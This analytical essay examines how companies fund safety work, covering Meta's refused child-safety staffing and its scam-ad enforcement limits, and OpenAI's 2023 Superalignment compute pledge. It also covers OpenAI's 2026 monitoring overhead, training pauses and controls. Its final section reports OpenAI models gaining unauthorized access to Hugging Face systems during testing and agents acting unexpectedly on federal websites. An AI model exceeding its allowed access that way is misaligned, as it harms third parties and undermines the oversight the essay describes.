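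The studies also cover some workplaces much better than others. About 130 of the papers include participants from the United States, but only nine include participants from Asia. Most of the research concerns older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for studies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety researchers there may need large amounts of compute, and they are unlikely to get it by offering to save product teams a few weeks of work.

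A larger problem is that most teams in any company, including product teams, would probably say they are short of resources. To show that companies treat safety teams worse, researchers would need to compare safety and product teams in the same company and budget round, using figures such as how many positions each requested and how many it got. Figures on layoffs would also help. If both kinds of team got 40 percent of the positions they asked for, the safety teams' complaints would be accurate but would not show a disadvantage.

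Even those figures could mislead, because a team that expects a refusal may ask for less. Suppose a safety team needs ten people, asks for five and gets four. Its success rate is 80 percent, but it has less than half the staff it needs. A product team that needs ten people, asks for 20 and gets ten has a success rate of only 50 percent.

Responsible-AI work probably did have a lower priority than product work, at least at the companies in these studies. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did responsible-AI work as unpaid volunteers, and companies seldom rely on volunteers to build their main products. Even senior responsible-AI practitioners often put product hiring first. This evidence is harder to dismiss as ordinary complaint, but it doesn't show that the priority was too low. A company may have good reasons to employ 20 people to build a product and one to check it,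 and Deng and colleagues cite no study that measures how much harm a second checker would prevent.

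## Meta's decisions on child-safety staff and scam advertising

Interviews with responsible-AI staff rarely include both a budget request and the response to it. Lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and leaks have made several requests and responses public at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta uses AI to rank the posts that billions of people see and to choose which ads to show them, so its staff who work on teenagers' well-being or fraudulent ads do AI safety work, even if Meta doesn't call it that.

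On child safety, managers argued mainly from politics and reputation and offered few figures, whereas on scam ads Meta had estimates of the revenue at stake, the likely fines and the cost of a remedy.

### Nick Clegg's request for 45 people

In August 2021, members of Instagram's well-being team asked for more staff to work on compulsive use, bullying and harassment, social connections, and suicide and self-injury. Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, took the request to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Clegg wanted 45 more employees, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff*. In *Blumenthal to Meta CEO*, his office's record of a January 2024 hearing, Senator Blumenthal describes a request for 45 to 84 engineers. The range probably reflects smaller and larger versions of the same plan.

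Clegg mainly argued that the work had become more urgent because politicians in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia were worried about young people's mental health. He also warned that the teams were understaffed and that Meta was not on track in any of its main well-being areas. Neither the senator nor the states that later sued Meta quoted any estimate from Clegg of how much harm the new staff would prevent or what a refusal might cost.

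The plan had the support of Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Naomi Gleit, a senior product executive, but it still failed. Clegg's assistant wrote that it "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities." The Senate committee that released the emails published no reply from Zuckerberg, so his reasons are not public.

The fullest account of what happened next is in a complaint against Meta by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023). In October 2021, Emily Dalton Smith, a vice president of product, told Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that well-being had received no new funding for 2022. In November, Clegg sent Zuckerberg a smaller request, arguing that Meta needed the additional staff to back up its public statements. Sandberg supported the request but promised nothing because of company-wide budget problems. Susan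 Li, later Meta's chief financial officer, replied that staffing was too "constrained."

Meta added more than 13,000 jobs that year, so the 45 positions would have been about one in 290 of them. Blumenthal's office estimated that 84 engineers would cost about $50 million and compared that with Meta's earnings of $9.2 billion in one quarter. The $50 million works out to roughly $600,000 per engineer, which looks like a full year's cost. It would be about 0.14 percent of a year's earnings at the same quarterly rate.

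Meta could clearly afford the staff, but the comparison doesn't show that refusing was a mistake. Managers elsewhere in the company presumably made their own cases for engineers, and nobody has published how many of those requests failed. Li may also have lacked engineers more than money. Dalton Smith thought Meta had invested heavily in well-being research and that its biggest gap was in applying the results to its products. Deng and colleagues found the same shortage of engineers at other companies.

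### The request that came before it

David Ginsberg, a product vice president at Meta, had asked for well-being engineers before Clegg did. In April 2019, he asked Zuckerberg to pay for engineers who would build tools against compulsive use. He cited growing scientific evidence, some of it Meta's own, that the average net effect of Meta's platforms on people's well-being was negative. Li told Ginsberg that the leadership team had declined.

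Within about two and a half years, executives requesting funding cited harm to users, political pressure and the company's public reputation, and Meta funded none of the requests. Before the third request, and a few weeks after Clegg's first email, The Wall Street Journal began publishing Meta's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Security managers had found that a well-publicized breach made funding easier to get, but this scandal did not get Clegg the money, at least not in time for his November request.

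One possible reason is that the scandal was about Meta's research. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports that, between Clegg's two requests, Zuckerberg suggested to Clegg and Sandberg that Meta do less research into harm, and observed that Apple did not seem to study such things. A company that gets bad press for measuring a harm can reduce that press by measuring less, which costs much less than fixing the harm.

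The choice of measurement also affects how urgent a request looks. In late 2021, Meta reported publicly that less than 0.05 percent of views on Instagram were of posts that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. An internal survey of about 300,000 people found that 6.7 percent of users, and 16.9 percent of those aged 13 to 15, had seen self-harm content in the past week. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office treats the gap as evidence of deception, but both figures could be accurate. If 0.05 percent of views are of harmful posts, a user who sees 140 posts a week has about a 7 percent chance of seeing at least one. A manager who sees only the first figure will probably think the problem is tiny.

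Evidence that a safety measure worked did not guarantee that Meta would adopt it if it threatened engagement. In an experiment called Project Daisy, Meta hid the number of "likes" on Instagram posts. One version hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own, and a milder one left them visible on some very popular accounts. Both reduced the negative comparisons people made between themselves and others, and the stronger version worked better. Safety teams usually lack a controlled test showing that their proposal works. Meta's researchers recommended the change in October 2020, but the state alleges that Meta decided against it because of the possible effect on its profits.

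### Meta's reply and the $17.1 billion settlement

A Meta spokesperson told Good Morning America that the Massachusetts complaint relied on selective quotes from hand-picked documents and left out the full context of how Meta made its decisions. The company also cited more than 30 tools and resources for teenagers and their parents. Meta's *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences* (2024) reproduces Zuckerberg's January 2024 Senate testimony, in which he defended the company's record on protecting teenagers. He said that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security, and that the company had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016.

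The objection that the states quoted selectively is reasonable, since they chose the emails to win a case. The spending totals are a weaker defense, because a company can spend $20 billion on safety and still turn down a project worth more than it costs, and because the totals cover many problems besides teenagers' well-being. To defend the refusal, Meta would have to show what the 45 people would have achieved and what it did with the positions instead.

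In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which it had presented as central to finding potential harms in its products. According to the state, Meta also cut at least 16 members of Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 positions in trust, integrity and responsibility.

Massachusetts quoted the emails in its complaint, and senators asked Meta for the correspondence in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). At a trial brought by other states, which began in August 2026, a former engineering director testified that Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety (Claims Journal, *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial*, 2026). Meta settled days into the trial (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, 2026), so the court never ruled on whether the allegations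 were true.

The states announced the official figure of $17.1 billion on August 26, 2026, subject to the court's approval. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the terms. Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Instagram and Facebook, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop showing like counts on teenagers' own posts. The last requirement resembles the change that Meta's researchers had recommended almost six years earlier. Some of the money is unrelated to child safety, because Massachusetts' share also covers claims over the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.

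Clegg could have made a strong case on loss avoidance alone if he had known about the $17.1 billion settlement, but nobody at Meta could have known that figure in 2021. Employing 84 engineers for five years at $50 million a year would have cost $250 million. Leaving aside the delay before Meta pays, that spending would have been recovered if the engineers had lowered the chance of the settlement by 1.5 percentage points. It is far from certain that more engineers would have lowered the chance at all, because the lawsuits were about product designs that the well-being team had no authority to change.

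The refused requests may have made the settlement more expensive, because emails showing that senior executives asked for safety staff and didn't get them are useful to a plaintiff. A safety team therefore has some leverage if it puts a request in writing, but a company's lawyers also have a reason to discourage written requests.

### Scam revenue against the expected fines

Meta had far more numbers on fraudulent advertising. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters obtained internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff and wrote a series of articles about the documents in 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes republished the series after it won an award.

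In late 2024, Meta staff projected that 10.1 percent of the year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true figure was lower, but he would not give it. He also said Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending against fraud and other abuse, and then went ahead with that spending. The $16 billion figure was therefore part of a budget justification, and people who want money for enforcement have a reason to favor a high estimate.

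A narrower estimate is that Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which Meta would earn from these ads in about 52 days. In November 2024, staff wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators over scam ads, and that leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

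Comparing $3.5 billion with $1 billion isn't a proper calculation of return on investment, because Meta would lose less revenue from a crackdown than the scam ads bring in. Meta sells its ads by auction, so when it removes a fraudulent bidder, another advertiser usually gets the space at a somewhat lower price. In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more to win an auction, and Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and only a slight fall in revenue.

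The $1 billion in expected fines also overstates what Meta stood to gain from preventing scams, because its staff regarded some fines as certain. Only the fines that spending on prevention would avoid count as a benefit of that spending. If better enforcement could have cut the expected fines from $1 billion to $700 million, it was worth at most $300 million to Meta, however much the scams cost their victims.

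### A ceiling on what enforcement could cost

Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would reduce Meta's total revenue by more than 0.15 percent, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. A manager reminded staff that this "guardrail" covered legitimate ads they blocked by mistake as well as fraudulent ones. Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

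If Meta did enforce the guardrail, it worked as the reverse of a protected share, because it capped the revenue the team could sacrifice. Even if all the lost revenue had come from the scam ads with higher legal risk, the $135 million limit would have been less than 4 percent of what those ads brought in over six months. Once the team reached the limit, more investigators would not have helped much without permission to sacrifice more revenue, because each additional scammer they caught would have reduced revenue further.

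Meta also banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or higher. A company that chose this threshold by weighing the two possible mistakes would consider banning one honest advertiser as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. Meta may not have reasoned this way, but the ratio suggests how little weight victims' losses had in the rule. Large customers had even more leeway. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

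The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) sued Meta over scam ads after the first Reuters article. It alleges that the company explicitly bars its safety teams from adopting any policy that materially affects profits. Meta strongly disagrees with the allegations. The guardrail supports part of this claim, but "any" is too strong because Meta did accept some loss of revenue.

Meta's safety teams were also short of staff and computing resources. In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because they upset advertisers and public figures. By early 2023, it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Safety staff also had to limit their use of computing resources because the company was devoting so much to virtual reality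 and AI. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or rejected 96 percent of users' valid reports of scam messages, and they hoped to reduce this to 75 percent.

Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads, and that user reports of these ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it is a weak measure of progress because Meta had ignored most reports, and people may stop sending them.

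### The price of checking every advertiser

Meta's staff knew that universal advertiser verification could reduce scam advertising. It means checking the identity of every advertiser before running its ads, so that a banned fraudster can't just open a new account. Google began to adopt it in 2020 and has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta's staff said the company could introduce it in any country within six weeks, but Meta decided against it because of the cost.

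| Meta's estimate | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from scam ads of higher legal risk | $3.5 billion | Six months |
| Expected penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion | Period not stated |
| Revenue that enforcement could cost | 0.15 percent, or about $135 million | First half of 2025 |
| Introducing universal verification | About $2 billion | All advertisers |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8 percent, or about $7.9 billion | One year at 2024 revenue |
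| Liability for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion | Europe and Britain, period not stated |

The last row shows what the same harm would cost Meta under a different law. Under existing law, Meta did not bear most of its users' losses, but regulators in Europe and Britain were considering rules that could make the company pay for them.

A rough calculation shows how much the law matters. It assumes that the $9.3 billion is a yearly cost and that Europe and Britain account for a quarter of the cost of verification. Introducing verification there would then cost about $0.5 billion and lose Meta up to $2 billion of revenue in the first year. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29 percent. If users' losses fell by the same proportion, Meta would avoid $2.7 billion of liability, slightly more than the combined cost and lost revenue. But if Meta thought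 such a law had only a one-in-ten chance of passing, the expected saving would be $270 million, and verification would look like a bad investment.

That calculation also makes lobbying attractive, because lowering the chance of a liability law reduces Meta's expected loss without reducing anyone's risk of being defrauded. Reuters found that Meta had a "playbook" for delaying mandatory verification. In Japan, regulators judged the company by searching its public ad library, so staff ran the searches regulators were likely to make and deleted the scam ads they found. Japan did not impose the rule that Meta feared. Stone said the deletions were not misleading, since ads removed from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms. They do, and some users must have benefited. But staff chose which ads to look for partly by what regulators were likely to search for, and those may not be the ads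 that harm users most.

Meta disputes that cost was decisive. Stone said that verification was not a complete solution and worked best alongside more effective tools. He said that 70 percent of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified, and that Meta had rejected one verification vendor, which charged at least $20 per advertiser, because the vendor's process took too long.

### The China team

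Meta earned $18.4 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. Facebook and Instagram are blocked there, but Chinese companies can use them to reach customers abroad. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024, staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed to invest significantly to reduce the growing harm, and Meta set up a team to deal with it.

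The team cut banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck," according to an internal document, and later disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on giving new Chinese ad agencies access to its platforms. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16 percent.

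Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Stone also said that Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 and gave up on bringing Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world so it could focus on the most serious harms globally.

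This is unusually good evidence of what a safety team achieves, because the problem shrank while the team was working and grew again after it stopped. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since Meta changed its rules for agencies at about the same time and scammers may have adapted anyway.

The team's results also made its cost easy to see. On $18.4 billion of revenue, the fall from 19 to 9 percent represents about $1.8 billion a year in banned ads, although Meta would have sold some of the space to other advertisers. The benefit went mostly to shoppers and investors in other countries, while the lost revenue appeared in Meta's accounts.

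In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protections for Meta's large Chinese partners. Asked whether Meta would punish the partners, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team checked that colleagues who worked on ad growth would not object, then proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month. Stone said those figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

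### A measured risk that still lost

The scam documents weaken the case that Meta refused Clegg's request for well-being staff because he hadn't put a number on the harm. Meta knew roughly how much scam ads earned, what fines to expect, what verification would cost and how much its China team had achieved. In 2025 it gave its handling of scams the highest possible risk score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. It still held back from stronger action against scam ads. Its estimates were imperfect, as Stone said, but few AI safety teams will ever have better ones.

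The more likely explanation is that most of the harm fell on people outside Meta. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a company weighs its spending against only its own losses, so harm to others is left out. Meta's staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. More accurate figures on victims' losses would have done little to change Meta's own calculation.

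External harm can't explain everything, because Google sells ads in many of the same countries and chose universal verification anyway. Perhaps the change cost Google less, or its managers put more weight on reputation or on users. Meta's managers also had some discretion. They considered adopting verification voluntarily in late 2024, partly to set their own terms and timetable before governments did.

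### Taiwan's fine of $180,000 per ad

Taiwan is a test of what happens when a government changes the incentives. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scams, it passed a law requiring platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024, the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

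Meta's staff calculated that the fines for refusing to verify its advertisers would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. They also estimated that about 18 percent of Meta's advertising there, or $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. This implies total ad revenue in Taiwan of about $1.9 billion, and fines on fewer than 11,000 ads would have matched that amount. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

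The design of the fine probably mattered as much as its size. Taiwan's fine applied to each scam ad, so removing one more always saved money, whereas a penalty of up to $1 billion for scams in general would be the same whether or not Meta removed the next ad. In 2025, Taiwan's government fined Meta only about $590,000 for four violations, a trivial amount for a company of Meta's size. A finance department that budgeted only for the fines it had paid would have badly underestimated the value of complying.

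Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent over the past year and impersonation scam ads by 94 percent. Meta's tests found that verification reduced scam ads by at most 29 percent. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads, while the ministry described particular types of scam after a year of several measures, including the ministry's own AI system for scanning ads.

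The rule also moved much of the harm to other countries. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified one in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in the others. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. Meta therefore recovered much of the revenue it lost in Taiwan, and people in countries without such a rule saw more scams. The ministry's figures cover only Taiwan, so they overstate how much fraud the rule prevented worldwide.

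Meta's staff concluded that only global verification would stop the scams from moving to other countries. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, they warned that regulators in the newly affected countries were likely to crack down too, although neither Reuters nor Stone could establish whether he received the notes. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, then postponed the announcement to the second half. The leadership later cancelled it without recording a reason.

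## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and its 20 percent monitoring cost

Meta limited how much revenue its enforcement staff could sacrifice, whereas OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety research in 2023. The researchers got far less than they expected. In 2026 the company took on a compute overhead of about 20 percent to monitor its models, and this time it spent the compute. The two percentages are measured against different totals, and managers approved the compute in different ways.

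### The pledge of July 2023

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a team they would lead to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. They wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later in the post, they wrote that this 20 percent would be used "over the next four years" and that they expected many teams to contribute.

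OpenAI justified the pledged compute by the size of the danger. It argued, without giving a probability, that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that existing methods of controlling AI relied on people being able to supervise it. Almost all of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a promised share of compute was probably a better way to fund this research than an ordinary budget round.

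The plan also depended on compute more than most research does. The team wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on the remaining problems with vast amounts of compute.

### What the team received

Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

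The team's compute came from OpenAI's regular quarterly allocation. Between allocations, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so the reasons for the refusals are unknown.

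The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

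Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but a team with a protected share of compute shouldn't need an influential leader to get it.

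The sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team. They also had reasons to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with losing their equity if they criticized the company. Leike's public posts support their main claim. There is no comparison with other teams, however, and OpenAI may have turned down most compute requests in those months. It also refused compute to Jerry Tworek, whose research had nothing to do with safety, though it had not publicly promised him any.

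According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 found that the team got even less, only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older chips are usually slower, so the team's share of chips can overstate its share of computing power. If it had 2 percent of the chips and they ran at half the average speed, it had about 1 percent of the computing power.

### OpenAI's reading of its promise

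In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period." It said it had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply, because Sutskever and Leike expected many teams to contribute. But they tied the compute to a single problem, the alignment of superintelligence, and said the new team's work would add to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Work on stopping ChatGPT from giving abusive replies would therefore count toward the pledge as OpenAI explained it in 2024, but not as Sutskever and Leike wrote it in 2023.

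A 20 percent pledge could require far more chips under a narrow definition of safety work than under a broad one. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and uses 120 of them for product safety and 20 for research on superintelligence. If all safety work counts, the company is already at 14 percent and needs 60 more chips to reach 20 percent. If only the research counts, it is at 2 percent and needs 180 more. Anthropic's published figure of 6 percent for safety also depends on which work is counted.

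### A fifth of what

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

These readings differ because "compute" can mean a stock of chips or an amount of computing. A team that gets a fifth of the chips for four years can do four times as much computing as a team that gets a fifth of one year's computing to spread over four years.

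In both cases, the promise covered the compute OpenAI had secured "to date," and the company kept buying more. To illustrate the effect, suppose that capacity is 100 units in the first year and triples every year. This growth rate is not an estimate of OpenAI's.

| What safety gets | Year 1 (capacity 100) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5 percent | 1.7 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.2 percent | 20 |
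| 20 units a year | 20 percent | 6.7 percent | 2.2 percent | 0.7 percent | 80 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 20 |
| 20 percent of each year's capacity | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 800 |

A company that gave safety 5 units a year could say it had kept its promise, although safety would have received half a percent of its computing over the four years. In the last row, safety receives 40 times as much.

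Many readers probably had the last row in mind. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years." This leaves out "to date" and sounds like a fifth of all the computing power the company would have until 2027. OpenAI's 2024 reply to the senators did little to correct that impression.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, since a contract signed before July 2023 for chips that arrive in 2025 might count. If OpenAI had already secured 1,000 of the 4,000 units in the example, a fifth of those would be 200 units, or 5 percent of the total.

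All this makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its literal promise. The team lasted about ten months, so at 5 percent a year it was due only about 4 percent of the secured compute. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent would be less than half of that if it is a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If it is a share of the company's capacity in the spring of 2024, which had presumably grown, the team may have received closer to what it was due. A schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year would require very little before the summer of 2026.

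There is a technical case for providing most of the compute late, because the team would have needed most of it after building the automated researcher. But the team also needed compute to build the researcher, and OpenAI refused its requests during that stage. If the company can refuse every request for three years without breaking its promise, a team can hardly rely on that promise when it plans experiments or hires people.

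To be usable, the pledge needed to state how compute would be measured, what total the percentage applied to, when the compute would be provided and which work counted, and to name someone outside the research leadership to check it. OpenAI could have promised safety researchers at least 5 percent of each quarter's research compute, measured in computing done. In the example, that 5 percent would soon have provided more compute than the 20 percent pledge, even if research used only half of the company's compute.

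### The pause and the monitoring cost of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorized access during testing to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI immediately paused some use of its most advanced models inside its research clusters and examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

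On August 18, OpenAI described the resulting delays. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, so some safety researchers could probably resume work before their colleagues. The Superalignment team had been in a much weaker position two years earlier.

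The company also expanded its monitoring and estimated the extra compute at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, happens during tests and reinforcement learning as well as when customers use a product. The monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, and all use of Astra with tools.

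A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, which determines how much compute the monitoring adds overall. If monitored inference is 10 percent of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring adds 2 percent to the total, and if it is 50 percent, the monitoring adds 10 percent. The monitoring would add the full 20 percent only if all of OpenAI's compute were inference and all of it were monitored.

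The covered share may also have changed quickly. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, and if it monitored customers' use of the model in the same way, the share probably rose sharply. But the spokesperson described the cost as internal research, which suggests a smaller share.

Even 2 percent would have been a real sacrifice that month. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute. The chips used for monitoring could have served some of the customers OpenAI turned away.

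However, the shortage makes the training pause look less costly, because a company short of capacity may be able to earn revenue by using the freed chips to serve customers. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did this. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no amount. Altman said the pause would affect later releases but that new models would still ship soon.

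### A research budget and a running cost

The Superalignment team had to get its compute approved again every quarter, which would have meant 16 reviews in four years. Managers could refuse a request without stopping anything that customers or other researchers were waiting for. By contrast, OpenAI made monitoring a condition of training, so a manager who wants to run a new model with tools has to pay for the monitoring or give up the run.

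A company can justify monitoring by the delay it avoids. Suppose a training run needs $100 million of inference, monitoring adds $20 million, and each month of delay costs the company $60 million in lost revenue. Monitoring pays for itself if it lets the run start ten days earlier, so the company doesn't have to estimate the probability or cost of a disaster. Alignment research that might help with models several years away is harder to justify this way, because no one has budgeted for a delay it would prevent.

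The compute used for monitoring also grows with the company's capacity. In the illustrative example where capacity triples every year, monitoring that covers 10 percent of compute would use 2 units in the first year, then 6, 18 and 54. Research, at 5 units a year, would use more than monitoring at first, but over the four years it would use 20 units while monitoring would use 80.

Spending on monitoring could displace spending on alignment research. OpenAI says its 2023 pledge covers safety work across the company. If that includes monitoring, the 54 units of monitoring in the fourth year would fulfill the smallest reading of the pledge, 20 units in total, in less than five months. OpenAI could then keep its pledge without giving alignment researchers any more chips. It has not said that it counts monitoring this way, but the wording of its reply would allow it.

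Monitoring can't replace the Superalignment team's research, because monitoring is meant to catch bad behavior in existing models, while the team was looking for ways to train future models that people would not be able to supervise. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research and using more alignment techniques during training. It published an estimate of the monitoring cost but not of the cost of the research.

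Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described a similar preference in May 2024, when they replied to Leike's resignation by emphasizing tests of the models then under development over theoretical work on future ones. A reasonable argument for this preference is that researchers can learn more from a real model than from speculation about one. The preference also favors the work that is easiest to justify in a budget round.

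Research groups have a reason to seek exemptions from monitoring if the compute for it comes out of their own allocations. Because monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute that work requires, a group with 1,000 chips could do only about 833 chips' worth of monitored work. It could avoid that loss by arguing that its experiments don't involve tools, or that its model is slightly less capable than Sol. Groups have less reason to look for exemptions if the company supplies the monitoring compute from a central pool, but that pool could be cut in the next budget round.

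The cost can also fall without making the models less safe. If engineers make the monitoring four times as efficient, the overhead drops from 20 to 5 percent. A law or promise requiring 20 percent spending would then reward waste, while a rule requiring monitoring would not.

### The September pause and the November rules

OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

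OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. If that is right, the company stopped training five days before the public heard about the government websites. Bad publicity could then explain the timing of OpenAI's announcement, but not why the pause began.

Several precautions are now permanent, according to the November account. Frontier training runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. The main burden of these rules is probably engineers' time and delays rather than compute. For instance, a researcher who used to train models on tasks involving live websites now has to build copies of the sites.

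Permanent rules, like a protected share, spare a safety team from arguing for each precaution again, but they still depend on the company that wrote them. In September, OpenAI called safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If the standard of evidence is still developing, executives have some freedom to decide how much evidence is enough.

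### What released the compute

The security incident, OpenAI's own framework and outside pressure are all plausible explanations for the 2026 spending. The order of events helps to distinguish them.

The incident probably explains the first steps. OpenAI restricted its research clusters right after it, before the Astra results and the public warnings of early September. The range of models it decided to monitor also suggests this. The company had rated Sol "High" for hacking ability, one level below Critical. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and during development once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI still applied the new monitoring to the training of models at Sol's level, so the Critical rule alone doesn't explain that decision.

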